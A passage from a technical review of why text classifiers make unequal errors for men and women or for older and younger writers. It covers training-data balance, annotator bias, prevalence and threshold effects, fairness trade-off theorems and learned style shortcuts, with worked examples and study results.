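With *p* = 0.8, an improvement on men's texts counts four times as much as an equal improvement on women's. This matters only where men and women use language differently, so that the same rule doesn't suit both. For example, *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification* (Huang and Paul, 2019) cites earlier research in which women were more likely to use the word "weakness" positively and men to use it negatively.

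Suppose that 70% of women's texts with this word are positive, 70% of men's are negative, and the classifier has no other information. If men wrote 800 of the 1,000 training texts that contain the word, 620 are negative (560 by men and 60 by women), so the classifier learns to treat the word as negative. It is then wrong about 30% of men's texts and 70% of women's. With 500 texts by each gender, exactly half would be negative, so the word would predict nothing and the classifier would be wrong about half of each gender's texts. Balancing the training texts closes the gap, but it raises the error rate for men as well as lowering it for women. Reducing errors for both would take more context or knowledge of the writer's gender.

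The training texts may also contain too few examples of a rare expression for a model to learn much about it. Suppose an expression appears in one in 1,000 texts by older people and never in texts by younger people. If older people wrote 5,000 of 100,000 training texts, only five contain the expression. Counting those 5,000 texts ten times adds no new examples. Neither does collecting more texts from the same few people, which is one weakness of the Polish tweets described earlier. Shah and colleagues also point out that balancing a collection often means discarding texts by the larger group, which leaves less to learn from.

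### The Wall Street Journal effect

The early evidence comes from programs that analyse grammar. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. Both learn from labelled examples, as text classifiers do, though neither classifies whole texts. For years, developers trained them mainly on Wall Street Journal articles from the 1980s.

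In 2015, Hovy and Søgaard reported that the accuracy of part-of-speech taggers was related to the writer's age. Shah and colleagues call this the Wall Street Journal effect. They say the taggers work best on language written by middle-aged white men because such men wrote most of the Journal articles used as training data.

In 2019, Garimella, Banea and colleagues looked for a similar effect of gender in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*. They used first names to infer the gender of the people who wrote 886 articles, and counted 96 women and 283 men. They trained taggers and parsers on women's sentences, on men's sentences, or on an equal mixture, with the same number of sentences each time. They concluded that the tools analysed women's sentences well whatever the training data, but needed training data by men to analyse men's sentences well, so men benefited from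 the newspaper employing so many of them.

*Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?* (Go and Falenska, 2024) repeated the parsing experiments and could not reproduce this pattern. The table gives the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

| Parser trained on | Original: women's sentences | Original: men's sentences | Repeat: women's sentences | Repeat: men's sentences |
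|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sentences | 83.2 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Men's sentences | 83.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Both | 83.5 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 83.7 |

In the original study, training on men's sentences closed the gap. In the repeat, women's sentences were easier to parse whatever the parser had been trained on, and Go and Falenska traced this advantage to a step meant to make the comparison fair. Garimella and colleagues needed equal numbers of men's and women's sentences, so they sorted both sets from longest to shortest and paired each woman's sentence with a man's of similar length. Because there were nearly three times as many men's sentences to choose from, this method favoured long ones. Men's sentences had been slightly shorter than women's on average, but the selected ones were about three words longer, and parsers make more errors on long sentences.

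Go and Falenska conclude that the original claims are not supported. But their results show a small effect in the direction selection bias predicts. Replacing women's training sentences with men's lowered the score on women's sentences by 0.7 points and raised it on men's by 0.7. On a simpler score that ignores the type of relation, both changes were statistically significant. Gender may not be the cause, because the men's training set also had longer sentences and more words in total, which would help a parser with the longer sentences in the men's test set.

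Go and Falenska did not repeat the tagging experiments, where the largest effects were on proper nouns. The tagger trained on women's sentences mislabelled 9.9% of the proper nouns in men's sentences, compared with 4.7% for the tagger trained on men's. On women's sentences, the tagger trained on women's mislabelled 5.0% and the one trained on men's mislabelled 8.4%. Proper nouns are the names of people and companies in the news, so the taggers may have learned which names went with which articles. Garimella and colleagues rule out a difference in subject matter because men and women covered similar topics, but they used only ten topics, too few to separate reporters who covered different companies.

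Both studies also left out the most relevant case, a parser trained on the articles in their original proportions (about three sentences by men for every one by a woman), so neither measured the gap that an ordinary parser would have had.

### Classifiers built for each group

If men and women use words differently enough to affect classification, a separate classifier for each should be more accurate than a shared one. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, tested this on Trustpilot customer reviews from five countries. For each gender and for two age groups, under 35 and over 45, he trained word embeddings and a classifier on that group's reviews and compared them with a version trained on a mixture.

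Separate classifiers raised the average F1 score for sentiment only slightly, from 61.9 to 62.2 when they were split by gender and from 55.9 to 56.4 when they were split by age. Across all tasks, the separate classifiers did significantly better than the shared one in 8 of the 30 comparisons and significantly worse in one, which was for topics in German reviews.

Huang and Paul built a neural network that uses the writer's gender, age and location during training but does not need them afterwards. They tested it and other adaptation methods on tweets about flu vaccination and on three sets of reviews. Adapting to gender improved on the best ordinary classifier by 5.2 points for Amazon music reviews, but by less than one point for each of the other three sets. Adapting to age helped almost as much, although the software that inferred age from profile pictures put only 68% of the users they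 checked in the right one of two age groups. Such inaccurate labels should have removed most of any benefit from knowing the writer's age, so the improvement more likely came from the more elaborate network. Huang and Paul do not give error rates by group, so it is unclear whether adaptation narrowed any gap.

In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) reused Hovy's reviews to test a multilingual version of BERT. They gave the model extra training in which it also learned to predict the writer's gender. This raised its average F1 for sentiment from 67.0 to as much as 68.6, but extra training on the same reviews without the gender labels raised it to 68.0. After further checks, they concluded that the gains came from exposure to reviews and to each language, and that none of the methods had taught the model much about how demographic groups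 write.

### Equal numbers, unequal errors

The same experiment is a good test of rebalancing because Hung and colleagues trained and tested on equal numbers of reviews from each group. The reference label was the reviewer's star rating. The table shows F1 scores for sentiment from the model without extra training.

| Country | Women | Men | Under 35 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 69.2 | 64.8 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
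| France | 69.3 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| Germany | 66.1 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 55.0 |
| United Kingdom | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| United States | 66.3 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| Average | 68.4 | 65.7 | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The classifier did worse on men's reviews in all five countries, by 1.9 to 4.4 points. The smallest test set had nearly 5,800 reviews by each gender, so none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. Extra training with gender labels left the average gap at 2.4 to 2.7 points. These results extend the finding from TalkLife to three languages besides English.

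Men's writing was not scarce in the pretraining data either. BERT models learn largely from Wikipedia, and Go and Falenska note that most of its editors are men. A shortage of texts should therefore disadvantage women, so, as with Thelwall's hotel reviews, it does not explain why the classifier misjudges men more often.

Sentiment scores showed no clear difference by age. They were identical in Denmark, with about 15,000 test reviews per age group, and chance could account for the differences in France and Germany. This is some of the best evidence available on sentiment in older people's writing, although "over 45" includes many people who are not old. Topic classification worked better on younger people's reviews in four countries (e.g. 56.1 against 52.2 in Denmark) and better on older people's in the United Kingdom (67.1 against 64.7). Training on equal numbers therefore did not guarantee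 equal accuracy by age, but the remaining differences did not consistently favor one age group.

For groups that texts describe, the mix of groups in the training texts can matter little. *DoDo Learning* (2023) tested detectors of abuse aimed at footballers and members of parliament. Detectors trained on abuse of men performed no worse when tested on abuse of women, and those trained on abuse of women performed slightly worse when tested on abuse of men. The targets' profession mattered more. A detector trained on abuse of footballers had an F1 score of 0.654 for footballers and 0.576 for members of parliament. In other cases, changing the training texts removes the problem almost completely, as when Díaz and colleagues retrained a sentiment classifier without the tweets that mentioned "old" or "young".

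A developer can also give one group's errors more weight without changing the texts. Worst-group training, the method tried on depression interviews, does this automatically. It narrowed the gap there but caused many more false alarms.

### What large language models have read

Researchers can rebalance a few thousand reviews but not the huge collections of text used to train large language models, so recent evidence on these models is indirect.

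*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a quotation. Even the strongest model was only modestly accurate. All the models identified White authors, particularly White men, significantly more often than other authors, and they did worst on Black women. They were also least likely to leave quotations by White men unattributed. A model can name an author only if its training texts included that person's words with the name attached, so the result suggests that the models have learned more about what White men wrote. It does not show whether they misclassify other people's writing more often, since a model can judge the sentiment of a text without knowing who wrote it.

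*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested the effect of style more directly, by rewriting test questions in the styles of many invented people and giving them to ten models. Fourteen of these personas were consistently among the worst for at least six of the models, regardless of the models' size, developer or release date. On a set of programming tasks, the persona's age, education and emotional tone were among the traits most strongly related to performance. On two reading tests, education and native language mattered most. These tasks are not classification, and a simulated 70-year-old may not write like a real one. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that newer or larger models are automatically unaffected by who is writing.

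On real posts, the nine language models in the TalkLife study had higher error rates for men, as the older classifiers did. If women's writing were generally scarce in the models' training texts, error rates should instead be higher for women.

### How annotators' mistakes disappear from the score

Label bias is harder to detect than selection bias, because the labels used to test a classifier usually come from the same source as the labels used to train it. Suppose 5,000 posts by men and 5,000 by women include 1,000 sad posts each. Annotators miss 200 of the men's sad posts and 100 of the women's, and make no other mistakes. A classifier that learns to reproduce their labels exactly will show no errors when tested against those labels, even though it misses 20% of the men's sad posts and 10% of the women's.

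This classifier makes no errors for either men or women when it is scored against the annotators' labels, but it misses 20% of men's sad posts and 10% of women's when it is scored against how the writers felt.

A perfect classifier would recognise every sad post, including those the annotators mislabelled "not sad". Measured against the annotators' labels, those posts would count as false positives, giving a false positive rate of 4.8% for men (200 of 4,200 posts labelled "not sad") and 2.4% for women (100 of 4,100). The perfect classifier would therefore seem less accurate and less fair than the one that copied the annotators' mistakes.

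Smirnov and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks such as TweetEval, which were labeled by people other than the writers, could overstate how accurate classifiers are and hide errors that fall mainly on one group. The gap on TalkLife became visible because the writers had tagged their own moods.

A classifier does not always reproduce all of its annotators' mistakes. If annotators overlook a fifth of men's sad posts through random inattention, most posts with similar wording still have the right label, and a model trained on many of them can learn the correct rule. The model learns the mistake when annotators consistently misread the same wording, for example if they usually label "could be better" as neutral when the men who write it are miserable. The gap in annotators' error rates between groups of writers therefore does not predict the size of the gap in a classifier trained on their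 labels.

### The gender and age of annotators

Some datasets, such as DICES and POPQUORN, include each annotator's gender and age, so researchers can compare the labels that different groups give to the same text. Annotation causes an error gap between author groups only if annotators misjudge one group's texts more than the other's. Suppose women call 30% of comments toxic and men call 20% toxic, whoever wrote them. A classifier trained on women's labels will flag more comments by both male and female authors than one trained on men's labels. To detect whether annotators misjudge one author group more, researchers need a dataset that records the gender or age of authors as well as annotators.

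The best-known example of annotators mislabeling one group's texts more often concerns race. Shah and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which hate speech annotators made more mistakes on posts by Black people because they did not consider the writers' background and norms. The enISEAR annotators' higher error rate on men's texts is moderate evidence of the same problem with gender in emotion labels. Li and colleagues collected texts that young people found toxic and adults did not. Their collection shows that the annotator's age can change the label, but not how often it does.

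Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, which discards the view of any group that is a minority among the annotators. If three of five annotators are under 30 and consider a joke harmless, it is labeled harmless even if the two older annotators found it offensive. Statistical models can instead estimate each annotator's reliability and weight their labels accordingly, and Shah and colleagues report that this produces much less biased labels than a majority vote. These models cannot correct a mistake that nearly all annotators share, because they estimate reliability largely from how often annotators agree.

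The other remedy keeps the disagreement. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) describes a hate speech classifier trained in two stages. The first stage uses only the text, and learns both the individual labels and how the annotators of each comment were divided. The second stage freezes that model and trains a small addition that adjusts the answer according to the annotator's demographic group. Each label's weight in this stage is:

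- weight = (1 − ρ) + ρ × α

Here α is higher when the text alone leaves the answer uncertain, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much α affects each label's weight. All labels count equally when ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, labels on clear-cut comments hardly count, so the addition learns mainly from the ambiguous ones. Such a classifier can predict that a comment would offend older readers more than younger ones, but someone still has to decide whose judgement a moderator should follow.

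### Labels from the writers

Writers are the obvious authority on the emotions in their own posts. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' labels for their posts with labels from human annotators and language models, using 27 emotions and "neutral". It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions for both humans and models. The language models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, but their average recall was only 0.50.

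Replacing human annotators with a language model may therefore bring labels somewhat closer to what writers felt. It would not necessarily remove a gender gap in error rates, since the language models tested on TalkLife made more errors on men's posts. Using one of them to label training data would pass those errors on to the classifier trained on that data.

Customer reviews allow a more direct test of label bias. Reviewers assign the star ratings themselves, so no annotator can misread the text. In experiments by Thelwall and by Hung and colleagues, classifiers trained on these ratings still did worse on men's reviews. Annotators' mistakes cannot have caused the gap in these experiments, though they may add to it elsewhere.

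A second argument comes from word lists, which do not learn from labelled posts. The people who rate single words for these lists also have no author to misjudge. Yet the three word lists in the TalkLife study mistook the sentiment of men's posts more often than women's, as did the six fine-tuned models. The lists' makers may have omitted words that men use to express feelings, which would be a kind of selection bias. But the gap appears in word lists, fine-tuned models and prompted models alike, which suggests that much of it comes from the posts themselves. Men's posts may contain fewer clues to how the writer feels.

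Having writers relabel their own posts does not work for hate speech, because someone who posts an insult may sincerely deny that it was one. Researchers can instead ask the people a comment targets, or tell annotators more about the writer and the setting, as Dorn and colleagues did when they had annotators judge each slur twice. Neither method yields a single correct answer, so for toxicity it may be impossible to tell how much of a gap between groups is classifier error and how much is disagreement over what counts as harm.

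## Causes in prevalence, thresholds and how much a text reveals

A classifier can make more errors on one group's texts even if both groups wrote equal numbers of the training texts and every label is correct. This can happen because one group's texts contain fewer clues to the answer, the property the classifier detects is more common in one group, or the threshold suits one group better.

### Less evidence in the text

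Suppose a classifier scores posts for sadness and flags those that score above 1. Posts that are not sad average 0, whoever wrote them. Sad posts average 2 if a woman wrote them and 1.5 if a man did, because the men in this example state their feelings less openly. Each set of scores follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*:

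- false negative rate for women = Φ(1 − 2) = 16%
- false negative rate for men = Φ(1 − 1.5) = 31%
- false positive rate for both = 1 − Φ(1) = 16%

The classifier applies the same rule to everyone but misses almost twice as large a share of men's sad posts as of women's. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for men would cut their false negative rate to 16% but raise their false positive rate to 31%. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves a similar general result for error exponents, a standard way to approximate error rates. If positives and negatives are equally common but harder to tell apart in one group, the groups have unequal errors even when each has the best possible detector.

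A difference in length could have the same effect. If every word adds a small, independent clue, the distance between the average scores of sad and other posts grows with the square root of the number of words. Men's posts would then need to be 44% shorter than women's to reduce the distance from 2 to 1.5. The words in real posts are not independent clues, so this is only a rough guide.

There is little evidence on how much text length contributes to measured gaps. Smirnov and colleagues compared TalkLife posts of 5 to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) without adjusting for length. Stowe and colleagues cite a 2024 study on AI detection in which Verma and colleagues found more errors on English learners' essays but could not tell whether language or length was responsible.

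There is more research on emotional expression. Smirnov and colleagues based their hypothesis about men's posts on a 2024 meta-analysis of difficulty describing feelings and a 2015 review by Chaplin, in which women were more expressive than men, particularly of positive emotions. They also cite a test in which classifiers recognised emotions more accurately in women's speech than in men's.

If expressiveness explains the gap on TalkLife, the gap should be larger for positive moods. The false relative difference between women and men averaged 14% for the five positive mood tags and 10% for the eleven negative ones. This supports the explanation only weakly, because "loving" had a smaller difference than eight of the negative tags. Missing evidence could also explain gaps by age, such as a model's failure to detect older patients' drug use when it appeared only indirectly in the notes.

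### Whether the writing or the model is responsible

Such a gap may exist because men's posts reveal less, so no classifier could classify them as accurately as women's. Alternatively, men's posts may contain the clues, perhaps in understatement or jokes, but the model has not learned to recognize them.

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the same information. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the extra error from using a type of model that cannot represent the right rule. Variance is the extra error from learning on a limited sample. If noise differs between groups, the gap can close only if the classifier gets more information or makes avoidable errors.

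To estimate how much more training data would help, they train the model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's errors:

- error rate with *n* training examples = α × *n*^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as *n* grows, while δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. When they predicted people's incomes from census records, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain however much data they added.

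Chen and colleagues also predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and the fitted curves suggested that more reviews of women's books might remove the gap. These groups are based on the gender of the book's author, not the reviewer. In tests on reviews written by men and women, Thelwall found the opposite pattern, with a gap at almost every training set size.

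A gap that remains after adding data could still come from the model, because δ contains both noise and bias. Noise is hard to estimate separately for text, which has thousands of features. Comparing the model with human readers helps. The enISEAR annotators had a higher error rate on men's texts, which suggests that those texts are harder to interpret. But the texts may still contain clues that the annotators missed, since strangers may overlook what a friend of the writer would notice.

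Better training may reduce errors caused by the model, but when the post itself is ambiguous, the classifier needs more context, such as the writer's earlier posts.

### When prevalence differs

Precision, prevalence and the two error rates are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group with *N* texts and prevalence *p*:

- true positives = *N* × *p* × (1 − false negative rate)
- false positives = *N* × (1 − *p*) × false positive rate
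- false positives / true positives = (1 − precision) / precision

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to analyse predictions of reoffending:

- false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a depression classifier has a precision of 66% and a false negative rate of 16% for both genders. If 27% of the women and 19% of the men are depressed, as in the DAIC-WOZ interviews, the false positive rates have to be:

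- women: 0.27 / 0.73 × 0.34 / 0.66 × 0.84 = 16%
- men: 0.19 / 0.81 × 0.34 / 0.66 × 0.84 = 10%

The identity does not determine which quantity must differ. If the false positive rate were 16% for men too, precision would be 66% for women and 55% for men.

Chouldechova applied the identity to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had called it biased because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants and its false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Its developer replied that its precision was similar for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the two groups could not have equal precision and also match on both error rates. If precision and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate would have been about 63% higher for Black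 defendants than for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups**: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the property, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class**: people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
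- **Balance for the negative class**: people who lack the property receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence. The reason takes two lines of algebra. Let *y* be the average score of people with the property and *x* the average score of those without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence:

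- *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*
- therefore *x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgements as well as to software.

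When prevalence differs, an auditor who calculates enough measures will therefore find a gap in almost any imperfect classifier. The auditor should choose the measure that matches the harm before seeing the results, and report each group's prevalence beside it. The identity can also be used to calculate how large a gap to expect. In the depression example, prevalence accounts for a gap of about 6 points in the false positive rate if both groups have the same precision and false negative rate, so prevalence alone would not explain a gap of 15 points. The theorem does not apply when groups have the same prevalence, as in matched template sentences, so it cannot justify a gap there.

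Prevalence can also change the error rates themselves, if a classifier uses it. Suppose the scores of depressed people average 2 and those of others average 0 for both genders. A classifier combines each score with the prevalence for that gender and flags anyone more likely than not to be depressed. The threshold is then about 1.5 for women and 1.7 for men. The classifier misses 31% of depressed women and 39% of depressed men, and wrongly flags 7% of women and 4% of men without depression. The texts are equally informative for both genders and the labels are correct, so the difference in prevalence causes the whole gap.

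### What a higher false positive rate can mean

A classifier can have a higher false positive rate for one group even when its information about that group is no worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) show this with the COMPAS data in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Their own model of violent reoffending had an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Discarding information about Black defendants lowered that rate, but it matched the rate for white defendants only once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

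A group's false positive rate also depends on its mix of harmless texts. In the invented comment table, the classifier wrongly flags 80 of 800 harmless comments by older people. If older people also posted 800 short thank-you notes and the classifier flagged none of them, their false positive rate would fall from 10% to 5%, even though the same 80 comments would still be withheld from the site.

### How one threshold creates or hides a gap

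If the sadness classifier scored all men's posts half a point lower than women's, men's sad posts would average 1.5 and their other posts −0.5, so the two kinds would be as far apart as they are for women. The table compares this shift with the earlier example, using a threshold of 1.

| Group | Average, other posts | Average, sad posts | Sad posts missed | Other posts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
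| Women | 0 | 2 | 16% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Men, less evidence | 0 | 1.5 | 31% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Men, shifted scores | −0.5 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.92 |

The gap in false negative rates is the same in both cases, but the threshold explains all of it only in the case of the shift. In that case, a threshold of 0.5 for men would give them exactly the same error rates as women.

A threshold that works well for one type of text often works less well for another. *READER* (2026) measured the accuracy of detectors of AI-written text with the best single threshold for the whole test set and with the best threshold for each type of text. Most of the existing detectors were less accurate with the single threshold. If men and women, or older and younger people, write different types of text, a single threshold could produce different error rates for them.

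A threshold can also make a real difference in evidence look small. These are the results for the example in which men's sad posts average 1.5 and women's average 2:

| Threshold | Other posts flagged, both genders | Women's sad posts missed | Men's sad posts missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 7% | 4 points |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 31% | 15 points |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
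| 3 | 0.1% | 84% | 93% | 9 points |

At a threshold of 0, the gap nearly disappears because the classifier flags half of the posts that aren't sad. An auditor who tested only that threshold could wrongly conclude that the classifier works equally well for both genders.

### A different threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to correct a trained classifier by choosing a threshold for each group. For two groups, one fixed threshold each is enough to equalise false negative rates (equal opportunity), but usually no pair of fixed thresholds equalises both false negative and false positive rates (equalised odds).

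The classifier then has to make some decisions at random. In the example with less evidence in men's posts, it could give women the same error rates as men by ignoring the scores of 22% of women's posts and flagging 16% of those at random. It would then miss 31% of women's sad posts, the same share as of men's, and men's error rates would not improve. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the division into noise, bias and variance, consider it ethically unjustifiable to randomise decisions this way in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

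Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under different rules for setting thresholds. A single threshold for everyone achieved 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity achieved 92.8% and equalised odds 80.2%. They argue that the lender should bear this cost because it, unlike the applicants, can invest in better predictions. But they recommend collecting better data first and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

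Corbett-Davies and Goel object that equalising error rates means treating people with the same risk differently. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using gender if it helps, and apply one risk threshold to everyone. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that if scores are calibrated within each group, the threshold with the lowest total cost is the same for all groups:

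- best threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a sad post is four times as costly as a false alarm, the classifier should flag any post with at least a 20% chance of being sad. In the example, suppose that 20% of each gender's posts are sad. A woman's post with a score of 1 then has exactly that chance. The threshold for men depends on what should be equal:

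| What is equal for men and women | Men's threshold | Men's sad posts missed | Men's other posts flagged | Chance that a man's post at the threshold is sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 31% | 16% | 27% |
| Chance of being sad | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 15% |

Using the same score threshold for both genders holds men's posts to a stricter standard, because they need a 27% chance of being sad before the classifier flags them. Equal opportunity is more lenient towards men's posts, flagging some that are less likely to be sad than women's posts it does not flag. The rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel favour falls between the two and leaves a 7-point gap between men and women in both error rates. It assumes that mistakes are equally harmful for everyone. They accept that differences in harm could justify different thresholds, for example if missing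 a distressed man had worse consequences than missing a distressed woman.

Ignoring gender in a decision can be unfair, though many people object to any use of gender or age. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a gender-neutral score overstated women's risk. As of 2018, US courts gave extra scrutiny to government decisions based explicitly on gender, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted gender-specific risk scores in 2016 because they were more accurate.

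Separate thresholds for men and women are hard to apply to text in practice because a website often does not know who wrote a comment. A site that guessed the author's gender would apply the wrong threshold to some people, and two thresholds would leave out non-binary authors. *MoSEs* (2025) describes a detector of AI-written text that needs no gender labels because it calculates a threshold from each text's linguistic features. This would narrow a gender gap only to the extent that those features account for it.

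Separate thresholds do not automatically reduce gaps either. When Xue and colleagues chose a pair of thresholds to maximise BERT's accuracy in detecting stigmatising language, the model classified 121 of 151 test notes correctly, up from 117. But the gap in sensitivity between notes about gender-expansive patients and other notes grew from 17 to 31 percentage points.

### Testing for each cause

The most informative check is to plot the scores of positive and negative texts separately for each group. If both sets score lower for men, the scores are shifted. If only the positive texts score lower, men's texts contain less evidence or the model fails to use it. The auditor should then repeat the comparison on texts of similar length and topic. If a gap of 15 points shrinks to 5, differences in length and topic account for about 10 of them. The auditor should match the texts carefully, because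 Go and Falenska found that one matching procedure had made men's sentences longer and harder to parse.

An auditor can check how prevalence affects precision by recalculating precision as if both groups had the same prevalence, keeping their measured error rates. In the depression example with error rates of 16% for everyone, this removes the gap between 66% and 55%. If a gap remains, the error rates must differ.

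Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve for each group. If the curves coincide, separate thresholds can equalise both error rates. If one curve is lower throughout, the scores are less informative for that group, and no choice of fixed thresholds will equalise both rates at a useful level. A prompted model that returns only a label gives one point per group instead of a curve. These points can still rule out a simple shift in scores if the model makes more errors of both kinds on one group's texts and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

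These tests describe the scores but can't always show how the classifier arrived at them. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics for labels, groups and scores. In one, the score depends partly on group membership, and in the other it depends only on a relevant characteristic that differs between the groups. A sadness classifier might likewise give women's posts higher scores because it has learned to recognise women's writing, or because those posts describe feelings more openly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the texts or examine the model.

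## Causes in what the model learns about gender and age

Words and habits of style that reveal a writer's gender or age can become shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being a reason for it. For example, a sadness classifier can learn to treat signs that a woman wrote a text as evidence of sadness. Shortcuts cause errors on texts that don't follow the training pattern, and these texts may come mostly from one group.

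### How a word becomes a shortcut

The best-known example comes from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues reported that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. Suppose that a tenth of 100,000 such comments are toxic:

- toxic comments with "gay" = 3% of 10,000 = 300
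- all comments with "gay" = 0.5% of 100,000 = 500
- toxic share of comments with "gay" = 300 / 500 = 60%

A comment with "gay" is then six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, so the model learns to raise the score whenever the word appears. This helps on the training comments, where the word is often an insult. But when a man on another website mentions that he is gay, the word still raises the score, and the classifier may wrongly flag his comment. A word that appears mostly in harmless training texts lowers the score and can cause false negatives.

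Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing the affected words. In the example, adding 2,500 harmless comments containing "gay" would lower the toxic share of comments with that word to 10%, about the same as for comments in general.

Park, Shin and Fung found the same problem with gender in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018). One classifier labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. Among other remedies, they added copies of the training comments with the gendered words swapped, so that "man" and "woman" appeared equally often with each label. They reported that their methods reduced gender bias by 90% to 98%. Swapping balances the two genders in the training comments but does not guarantee few errors. If nearly all the comments that mention women are sexist, the classifier may learn from the swapped copies to flag harmless comments about men too.

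Words for age can become shortcuts in the same way, as "old" and "young" did for the retrained sentiment classifier.

This kind of shortcut would produce false positives for women, so it does not explain why some language models missed hateful statements about women in the matched sentences from 2026.

### The author's style as a cue

A classifier can also respond to an author's gender or age when the text never mentions it. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise tweets that mention another user, using a collection of about 175,000 tweets labelled with the author's gender and age. They used equal numbers of tweets by men and women, and equal numbers with and without a mention, but made mentions four times as common in men's tweets. In a separate test, they did the same for younger and older authors.

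| Author group | Training tweets with a mention | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Women | 20% | 12.3% | 23.0% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 80% | 24.9% | 16.5% |
| Aged 35 or over | 20% | 9.9% | 26.4% |

The network reported mentions too readily for the groups that had used them more often in training. It did not need to identify the author reliably to do this. Suppose the style of a tweet indicates the author's gender correctly 70% of the time. In the training data, the share of masculine-looking tweets with a mention is then:

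- 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%

For feminine-looking tweets the share is 38%, so even a rough guess at gender helps to predict the label.

To check whether the network was using such cues, Liu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the author's group and estimated which words each network relied on. The two sets of words overlapped more when the training data were more skewed. With balanced data, the first network reported mentions at similar rates across groups.

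The experiment shows that a classifier can learn this shortcut, but not how often classifiers learn it from ordinary training data. The skew was far larger than, for example, the difference in depression rates between the women and men in the interviews described earlier. Some of the cues may also have been matters of subject rather than style, such as a reference to a husband.

### Removing the style cues

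Liu and colleagues then added a layer that gives each word a weight before the classifier processes it. During training, one network uses the weighted words to predict the label, and another uses them to predict the author's group. The layer learns weights that help the first network and hinder the second. The table compares the gaps, in percentage points, for this method and two others.

| Training method | False positives, by gender | False negatives, by gender | False positives, by age | False negatives, by age |
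|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, no correction | 11.6 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Skewed data, reweighted | 12.7 | 10.2 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Skewed data, added layer | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Extra tweets to balance the data | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The layer removed about half to two thirds of each false positive gap and about 70% of each false negative gap, while accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. With a different type of network, accuracy fell by 1.7 points in the gender test and 2.6 in the age test. Adding tweets worked better on every measure and raised accuracy, but labelled tweets from the right authors are expensive to collect.

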